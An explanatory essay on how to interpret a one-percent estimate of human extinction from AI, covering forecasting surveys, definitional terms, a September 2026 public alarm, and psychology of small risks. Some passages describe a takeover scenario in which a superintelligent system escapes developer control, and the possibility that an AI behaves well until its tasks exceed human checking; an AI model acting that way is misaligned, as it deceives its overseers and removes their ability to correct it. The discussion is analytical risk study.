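# Whether a One-Percent Chance of Human Extinction Counts as Reassuring

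## What does a one-percent chance of human extinction mean?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Scholars have studied its possible causes for several decades, and these now include artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the concern about AI involves superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would exceed human ability at every cognitive task. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, links one scenario most directly to extinction. In this scenario, developers lose control of a system that has superhuman planning ability and goals that do not fully match human ones. The system then pursues those goals and changes the environment so much that people cannot survive. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many other leading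 researchers consider extinction from AI highly unlikely.

Expert estimates of the risk range from effectively zero to near certainty, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI hazards. Some forecasters put it near one percent, which people often take as good news. But the agencies that regulate carcinogens, nuclear reactors and aircraft act on risks thousands of times smaller. Comparing those risks with the one-percent estimate first requires knowing what kind of number the estimate is.

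### A degree of belief

Many familiar probabilities come from counting. An insurer can say that one percent of a group of drivers will crash this year because it has past records of thousands of similar drivers. Nobody can do this for human extinction because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh writes, "We have no similar extinctions to draw on." ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that some hazards are so rare that they leave little evidence, some have no precedent, and some arise from trends that interact in ways too complex for anyone to assign odds with confidence. AI is mainly an unprecedented hazard, so researchers have to rely on expert judgment.

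A one-percent estimate of human extinction from AI is a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects it to happen given what they know. Someone who sincerely holds this belief thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100. For ordinary events, we can check such beliefs by comparing many forecasts with what happened. If a weather forecaster gives a one-percent chance of rain on each of a thousand days, it should rain on about ten of them. We can't check extinction forecasts this way, because extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to check them.

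Critics distrust these numbers altogether. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. Some people who offer estimates concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains some of the best-known estimates, offered them as showing only "the right order of magnitude". Read that way, one percent means anything from roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. The lack of data does not favour zero either, since zero would also be a guess.

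### Extinction, disempowerment and p(doom)

Extinction is a much stricter condition than catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that a pathogen lethal to 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, used a similar threshold, counting a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. At today's population, that would require killing more than 99.9999 percent of people.

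Some related terms cover more than extinction. An existential risk, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition, threatens to prematurely end intelligent life that originated on Earth or to permanently ruin its chances of a desirable future. This could include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to AI systems, which researchers call disempowerment. "Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold, but proposals include ten million deaths and the death of a tenth of the world's population.

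The loosest term is p(doom), AI-industry shorthand for the probability of doom. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Axios explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An executive with a p(doom) of 20 percent may therefore not disagree with a forecaster who puts extinction at one percent. Figures also change meaning as people repeat them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes to AI researchers "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but the researchers had answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

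### Cause, condition and time horizon

Even an estimate for literal extinction is incomplete until the forecaster says which causes it covers. Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the coming century, including a one-in-ten chance from AI.

The condition attached to an estimate can matter even more. Some estimates assume that somebody builds superintelligence, and others leave that open. If S stands for the arrival of superintelligence within the period and E for extinction caused by AI, then

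P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S).

Suppose that AI short of superintelligence poses almost no extinction risk. One forecaster may reach an overall estimate of one percent by treating superintelligence as certain to arrive and giving it a one percent chance of killing everyone. Another may reach the same estimate by giving superintelligence a ten percent chance of arriving and a ten percent chance of killing everyone if it does. The second forecaster's estimate would rise to ten percent once superintelligence arrived.

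Much scepticism about AI extinction concerns only P(S). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's achievements so far do not show that it can improve itself autonomously, which is how superintelligence is supposed to arise. A reader who finds this persuasive should lower P(S), but the argument gives little reason to think that superintelligence would be safe if it came.

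A follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament suggests how much estimates of extinction risk can depend on assumptions about AI progress. It covered superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments on shorter-term questions. The respondents' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.225 percent. When they were asked to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour, or something comparably transformative, had arrived by 2070, their median estimates were 1 percent for extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200.

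The last of these figures also reflects a longer time horizon, the period that an estimate covers. To compare estimates with different horizons, an analyst can convert each to an annual rate. Spreading a total probability P evenly over T years gives an annual probability of

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T),

which for small P is very nearly P divided by T. One percent over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 comes to about 1.4 in 10,000 a year. One percent over ten years comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year, more than seven times as much.

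For natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, researchers have a long record to work from. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. A one-percent chance spread over 74 years gives an annual risk more than a hundred times that upper limit, and spread over ten years, nearly nine hundred times. The limit may be somewhat too low for the present because the calculation doesn't account for the fragilities of modern civilisation.

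In public debate, people easily misstate the period a risk estimate covers. During the alarm of September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" was more than 10 percent. Shendruk quotes the post but then restates the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

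### Terms from safety regulation

Regulators distinguish individual risk, the chance that a hazard kills a particular person or makes them ill, from societal risk, the chance that one event kills at least a given number of people. A thousand accidents that kill one person each add as much to average individual risk as one disaster that kills a thousand, but only the disaster counts as a large societal risk. For extinction, the two risks are equal. If there is a one-percent chance that everyone dies in the next ten years, each person who would otherwise live through the decade has a one-percent individual risk from that cause.

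A de minimis risk is one that regulators consider too small to regulate, and they often set the threshold at one in a million over a lifetime. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 500 people has an expected loss of 0.5 deaths.

### The range of estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Different, randomly chosen groups answered three versions of the extinction question. One version set no time limit and asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from "future AI advances". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave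 very large estimates, which hardly affect the median. When the question set a limit of 100 years, the median was again 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent.

In the remaining version, which was about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the result is a reason not to read much into small differences between the medians. Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the format of such questions can also affect the answers.

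The survey is also out of date. Its respondents expected, in aggregate, that AI would take 27 years to become able to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Klainerman recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The researchers surveyed in 2023 badly underestimated the speed of progress, at least in mathematics, and they formed their views on extinction with the same expectations about the future.

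The 2022 tournament is older still, but it required much more work from each participant. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. From June to October they made forecasts, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers after discussion. Because the answers couldn't be checked until 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the other forecasters' answers and earned a better score for a closer prediction. Nobody knows whether people who do this well also forecast more accurately over many decades.

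The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people dead within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people dead within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

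One percent by 2100 thus falls between the two groups' medians for extinction. Participants with low estimates doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. They also stressed the practical difficulty of killing everyone, since an AI would have to hunt down small, remote communities that posed no threat to it. Participants with higher estimates pointed to the rapid progress of the preceding decade. All of them submitted their final numbers by 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

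The superforecasters also place most of the risk after 2050. Subtracting each median from the next is a rough method, but it gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 8 million up to 2030, 1 in 67,000 from 2030 to 2050, and 1 in 14,000 after that. Someone who accepts their total for the century but expects superintelligence within a few years would have to shift much of that risk to earlier years.

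Most newer surveys cover something other than extinction or use unrepresentative samples. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the plainest question from 2023 but added the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer beforehand was already in the 40–60 percent band. The added assumption may have raised the answers, and the audience was self-selected.

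A much larger expert study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concerned lesser harms. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The organisers explain in *Prioritizing risks from AI* that more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, counted as catastrophic, which is a low threshold by the standards of extinction research.

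The closest recent successor to the tournament is an expert panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The published results give no figure for extinction. In 2022 the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. If that ratio still held, the 2026 answers would imply extinction estimates of about 0.5 and 2.5 percent, but this is a rough guide at best because the two panels had different members.

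## Who has found estimates of a few percent or less reassuring?

In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay, *AI is easy to control*, on a new website, AI Optimists. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about one percent. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes them calling this "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk". A tail risk is an unlikely, extreme outcome. Belrose and Pope clearly meant the estimate as good news, but they did not dismiss the risk.

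### The argument over one percent

Belrose and Pope's case for optimism rests largely on how much control developers have over an AI system. Developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, meaning the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can choose what the system sees in training, wipe its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Parents and teachers have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments because they can't edit a child's brain directly. Belrose and Pope thought that training would tend to break up any secret plan to kill people, because the system could use the circuitry behind the plan for something more useful. They also expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

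Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objects that an easy technical solution helps only if people use it. Byrnes expects uncontrolled AI systems to exist alongside supervised ones, because somebody will want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, whether to win a war, to make money or just to see what happens. Byrnes therefore doubts that anyone can think "carefully and fairly" about the subject and arrive at one percent. But Byrnes means the chance that a catastrophic AI takeover will ever happen, while Belrose and Pope gave a figure for extinction. People could survive a takeover, so the estimates may differ partly because they are for different outcomes.

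Byrnes also points out that the essay takes its evidence from large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, and may not apply to AI trained in other ways. Belrose disagreed in the comments under Byrnes's essay, saying that the argument covers almost any system whose developers adjust its internal workings directly. Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, argues that having a system's weights is far from understanding what they do.

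Two other commenters, Sam Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, asked how control would carry over to AI much smarter than people. Greenblatt accepted that each generation could keep the next in check if it could reliably give its successor the right aims. The argument could fail if developers had only safeguards that stopped an AI from causing a disaster while it worked for them, because such a system might behave well until it took on tasks too difficult for people to check. Greenblatt suggested a risk of around 15 percent even from AI of roughly human ability, because companies would run enormous numbers of these systems at high speed. Seth Herd added that even if alignment (making AI systems do what people want) were easy, the risk would not be close to one percent, because powerful AI would be in many hands and somebody would misuse it or make a mistake.

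These critics all objected that the one-percent estimate was too low. They did not discuss whether a one-percent chance of extinction would be acceptable if the estimate were right.

If AI poses a one percent risk of human extinction by 2100, the claim that it is "not the dominant source of risk" can be true only if some other human-made danger, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, poses a greater one. The long survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the risk from all natural hazards together is far less than one percent over the same period.

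### Four meanings of "low"

People who call an extinction risk of a few percent low may mean that it is small but still worth acting on. Belrose and Pope's wording fits a mild version of this view. A stronger version is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members put the chance that AI kills everyone at one or two percent and still want a sizeable part of the US federal budget spent on alignment research. They think the difference between 1 percent and 60 percent matters little to whether governments should be doing much more. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise describes even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone as "an obvious cause for extreme alarm".

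"Low" can also mean lower than feared. In effective altruist circles, someone who says one or two percent can seem wildly optimistic, because friends and colleagues may regard extinction as nearly certain. Shendruk lists the estimates of some well-known figures, including more than 80 percent for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone who has just read that list could reasonably feel relieved to hear one percent. A patient who expected a surgeon to quote even odds of dying would also be relieved to hear one percent, but would still ask what the hospital was doing about the remaining risk.

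A third meaning of "reassuring" is that the risk is small enough to ignore. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, comes fairly close to this view. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough. In 2025 he took part in a podcast debate, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, over whether p(doom) was about 50 percent or less than 1 percent. Marcus does worry about other dangers from AI, so his view is a reason to set extinction aside but not to leave the technology alone.

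Byrnes gives the most direct evidence that a low estimate has made anyone complacent. Byrnes says that some people trying to build AI very different from language models read Belrose and Pope's essay as further confirmation that their work was "fine and (practically) risk-free". If so, they took comfort from an argument that may not apply to their own systems. But this evidence is anecdotal, since Byrnes points to one example and does not say how many such people there are. The book's website likens Silicon Valley's talk of p(doom) to swapping baseball cards, but that is only an impression, and it concerns high numbers as much as low ones.

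Finally, someone who thinks AI extinction is impossible may still give a fraction of a percent, because the survey requires a percentage or because zero sounds arrogant. Examples are hard to find, since people who do this have no reason to announce it. Some of the answers behind the superforecasters' median of 0.0001 percent by 2030 may be of this kind, but it is impossible to tell from the median which participants worked out a tiny probability and which meant zero. In opinion writing, people who reject the idea usually say so without giving a number, as Tenbarge (2026) does in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*.

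Shendruk, a journalist, reported on the tournament but took no comfort from the superforecasters' low medians. Individual estimates in nearly every group ran from zero to about 75 percent, and the highest group median, among general experts on extinction risk, was 4.75 percent. Shendruk thinks combining such guesses produces only "a single baseless number". On that view, the low estimates deserve no more trust than the high ones, and the reason to worry less about extinction is that AI is already harming people in other ways.

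### How likely would extinction have to be?

There is better evidence on how the public weighs a chance of extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues ran five online studies between 2022 and 2024, four in the United States and one in China, and reported them in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). The questions covered extinction from any cause, including AI.

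In the first study, 185 Americans gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers also asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 percent. Among 143 people in China, the median estimate was 15 percent and the median threshold was 40 percent, though neither differed significantly from the corresponding American answer. Two later groups of Americans gave lower median thresholds of 20 and 22 percent. In both countries, about three-quarters of participants put the chance of extinction at one percent or more.

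These people are not necessarily complacent about a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies, because "the very highest priority" is a demanding standard. The Americans in the first study thought the world was spending about 2 percent of its income on reducing extinction risks and should be spending 11 percent (both medians). In another study, 251 Americans ranked eight social issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

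The answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. In the first study, 62.7 percent of participants agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. Yet 71.4 percent set the probability of extinction required for that priority above their own estimate, which implies that it should not be the highest priority yet. At least a third of the participants must therefore have given both answers.

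Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked one group to consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They did this to make the much larger scale of extinction easier to see. This group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent in the control group. But when participants chose between spending limited resources on preventing extinction and on current problems such as healthcare, the two groups answered almost identically.

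Another experiment, with 568 Americans, gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability and so makes small chances of enormous losses important. Most participants passed the practice questions. The training did not change their priorities, nor did it significantly change how likely extinction had to be for them to make it the top priority. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, which was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the control group. As a result, more of the trained group thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority (77 percent, compared with 61 percent of the control group).

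Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, whatever they believe about the odds. Alternatively, participants may have cared more about people who are suffering now, or doubted that anyone knows how to reduce the risk. Between 21 and 27 percent of participants in the three surveys said that extinction in the next 100 years would be neither good nor bad, and for them even a high probability might not matter much. The control groups in the two experiments leaned slightly in opposite directions on the same scale, one towards preventing extinction and the other towards current problems, so the results don't support a firm conclusion about what the public thinks. Nobody in these studies had to say how they would feel about a one-percent chance of extinction from AI in particular.

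### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the accusation that made the post famous, that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate, not that it was faked, and that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

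The next day Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in the post where he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, and describes an online panic among people who had not known that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. Axios points out that inside an AI company, a 10 percent estimate can express great uncertainty about a new technology. People outside heard it as if Boeing's head of safety had given the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's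 estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development.

Other commentators dismissed the alarm. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers they did not need to worry about human extinction within five years. Marcus accepted that at least some people at the companies sincerely believe in the danger, but argued that they have never convincingly explained how a superintelligent AI with a motive to take over would go on to kill everyone. Marcus also blamed a decade of such warnings for drawing more investment into the companies. Tenbarge called the episode a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. Ball thought the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate,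 and that critics should challenge its framing rather than its probabilities.

These writers were calm because they did not believe the warning or did not trust the people giving it. They did not argue that a real 10 percent or 1 percent chance of extinction would be tolerable, so their articles are not evidence that people find small extinction risks reassuring.

Most Americans did not dismiss the danger either. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that September. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 48 percent agreed AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Only 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents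 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Many people already held these beliefs before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 percent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The article discusses why this belief changes so little in people's lives, and gives the example of a hypothetical reader who sees Hubinger's warning and opens a chatbot within the hour. Such a reader need not be complacent, because one person who gives up chatbots does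 almost nothing to reduce the risk. People who think the danger is real may sensibly look to governments instead, and 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among American liberals but not conservatives, although both groups had access to the same expert estimates. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

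The size of Hubinger's estimate cannot fully explain the alarm. Hinton had already given a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither estimate caused a comparable panic. In September, Hubinger's estimate came with a resignation, an accusation of recklessness and an admission that the company had no plan. Any of these could have made people take a familiar number more seriously.

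The episode is also a poor guide to how people would react to one percent. A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year, more than 75 times the annual risk of a one-percent chance spread over the years to 2100. People could be alarmed by the first and untroubled by the second without contradicting themselves. The polls don't settle the matter, because their questions were about "moderate" chances or general concern, not a stated probability. In the Politico poll, the people most likely to accept a one-percent estimate were probably among the 22 percent who saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's figure combines those two answers and does not show how many people who chose "very small" still wanted a pause.

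## Why can one percent feel close to zero?

Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people respond to unlikely harms such as floods, car accidents and painful shocks. Participants tend to err either by fearing an unlikely outcome almost as much as a likely one or by acting as though it could not happen. A one-percent chance of extinction could provoke either reaction.

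### Overreaction to vivid risks

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) used the title phrase to describe reacting to how bad an outcome is while paying little attention to how likely it is. He argued that strong emotion keeps people from thinking about probability, so those who can picture a disaster clearly may hardly care about the odds. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans gave up flying and some bought gas masks.

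Sunstein's best evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some people were asked to imagine an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others one with a chance of a $20 penalty. Everyone then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For the penalty, the median payment was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The penalty group followed the odds fairly closely, but the shock group mostly responded to the thought of the shock.

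Rottenstreich and Hsee found something similar with prizes. People preferred a prize with little emotional appeal to a more emotional one when they were certain to win, but preferred the more emotional prize when the chance of winning was low.

One percent did not feel like zero to the people in the shock experiment. Even those facing the cash penalty would typically pay a dollar to avoid it, five times the expected loss of 20 cents. If extinction frightened people the way the shock did, a one percent estimate would alarm them nearly as much as a 99 percent estimate.

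These payments were hypothetical, however, and Sunstein got a less clear result when he asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer, and others read that it was gruesome and intensely painful. With the plain description, the average payment rose from about $71 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 to $194 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241. The proportional increase was smaller for the gruesome cancer, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment better supports the simpler conclusion that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities whether or not they are upset. Overall, the students would pay only about twice as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large.

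Sunstein also describes research by Peter Sandman and colleagues, who compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a natural radioactive gas. People felt far more threatened by nuclear waste even when the risk was identical. The difference was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater.

Such fears sometimes come from believing that a disaster is likely, rather than from ignoring probability. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggest that critics of nuclear power react strongly because they think a catastrophic accident is quite likely. Few people see the inside of a reactor, so they rely on the news, which covers breakdowns more than normal operation. A belief that disaster is likely can't explain the shock experiment, because participants were told the odds, but it is hard to rule out outside a laboratory.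 The people who panicked about AI in September 2026 may have paid too little attention to probability, or they may have believed that the chance of extinction was about 10 percent.

### Treating small risks as zero

Sunstein recognised that people can also neglect probability by treating a real risk as if it did not exist. They tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and they put a risk that seems small enough in the safe category along with risks thousands of times smaller.

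*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports an experiment in which participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at chances ranging from 1 to 90 percent. Their average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1 percent, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1 percent, and it persisted over 50 rounds. The researchers compare this with behaviour towards real hazards, which people seem either to dismiss or to worry about too much.

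An average can hide a split in how people respond to a small risk. If half of a group would pay nothing to avoid a risk and the other half would pay twice its expected loss, the average payment equals the expected loss, although nobody is responding in proportion to the risk. The same could be true of public reactions to a one-percent chance of extinction. A survey might show moderate concern on average when some people are terrified and others aren't worried at all.

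A loss of $40 is trivial beside extinction, but the split also occurs when people have more to lose. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports that many people would pay nothing for insurance against a large, unlikely loss, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. People's worry explained their bids much better than their estimates of the odds did. Among participants given only vague information about the odds, bids hardly changed when the researchers made the chance of loss 1,000 times greater.

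Vague odds also made people less likely to pay nothing and raised the bids of those who did pay. Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are extremely vague, which is a reason to doubt that people will automatically dismiss the risk. They might dismiss it more easily if they were given an exact figure of one percent than if they were told that nobody knows the odds.

An older experiment by Slovic and others used a farm management game to study how people treat unlikely losses that would ruin them. Players chose whether to insure against five natural hazards. Less likely hazards caused larger losses, so each hazard had the same expected loss of $495. Insurance against each one cost $500.

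| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |

Only a third of players insured against the largest loss, even though it would have meant losing the farm. Traditional economic theories of insurance predict the opposite, because people should be most eager to avoid losses they could not bear.

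*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), which reports this research, considers two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves when a probability falls below some threshold. Alternatively, each additional dollar lost may hurt less than the one before, so losing $247,500 feels much less than 125 times as bad as losing $1,980. The game alone can't show which is right, because the largest losses were also the least likely. The same difficulty arises with extinction, where people may be discounting the one percent, the eight billion deaths, or both.

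Ignoring some small risks is sensible. Slovic and colleagues point out that nobody could live a productive life while worrying about falling elevators, bursting dams and exploding televisions. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, add that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, which may put off even otherwise careful people from insuring against it. A member of the public would find it very hard to find out the probability of human extinction from AI.

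Sunstein gives the example of a 1-in-500,000 risk, which an individual may reasonably ignore but which deserves a regulator's attention if 200 million people face it. About 400 of them would be harmed. A one-percent chance of death is 5,000 times larger, so ignoring it is much harder to justify, even for an individual.

Some people also assume that a disaster will not happen to them. *High Stakes Decision Making* gives several examples, including the chemical industry before the Bhopal disaster of 1984. It also reports that many residents of places considered for nuclear waste facilities dismiss the risk as negligible. Yet nuclear waste aroused great fear in Sandman's research, so the nature of a hazard does not determine how people respond to it.

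People don't always treat a one percent risk as safe. Sunstein describes the certainty effect, in which people value eliminating a risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some risk behind. They care much more about going from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3 percent. If one percent already felt like zero, they would have no reason to place extra value on eliminating it.

### Learning from experience

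In most of these experiments people read or heard the odds before they decided. When people learn about a risk this way, they usually give small probabilities too much weight, according to prospect theory, an influential account of choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory values a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome, v(x), by a decision weight, w(p), in place of its probability p:

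V = Σ w(p) × v(x).

The weight w(p) that people give a probability p is inferred from their choices and may differ from what they say about the odds. For small probabilities, w(p) is typically larger than p, so a one-percent chance affects the decision more than it should.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found the reverse when people had to discover the odds for themselves. The researchers gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked, and each press showed one possible result. When they felt ready, they chose which gamble to play for money.

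In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points. Of the 25 students who read a description of the options, 36 percent took the gamble. Of the 25 who learned about the options by pressing buttons, 72 percent took it, even though the gamble's expected loss was slightly higher, at 3.2 points.

The typical student in the second group pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven tries almost half the time. Twelve of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its true rate. All twelve gambled, as did six of the other thirteen. Across the six problems in the experiment, 78 percent of students saw the rare event less often than its true rate.

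The students also gave more weight to what they had seen recently. The results from the second half of their button presses predicted 75 percent of their choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. A person is unlikely to have seen a rare event recently, so this habit reduces its influence even on people with plenty of experience.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's objection that someone who has never seen a loss may judge the evidence well and still underestimate the risk, because the sample is misleading. Barron and Ursino argue that misleading samples explain only part of why people underweight rare events. The dispute matters less for extinction, because everyone's sample is misleading in the same way. No living person could have seen humanity go extinct, however high the risk has been.

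The events that Hertwig and colleagues called rare had a 2.5 to 20 percent chance of occurring. The problem of small samples would be worse for an event with a one-percent chance, since there would be a 93 percent chance of not seeing it in seven tries.

Safe experiences can also discourage precautions directly. Slovic and colleagues describe how each safe trip rewards drivers for leaving the seat belt off and punishes those who put up with the discomfort of wearing it. Someone who has used AI systems every day for years without harm may similarly come to feel that AI is safe. Those years provide some evidence about ordinary use of existing systems, but very little about whether a future superintelligence would kill everyone.

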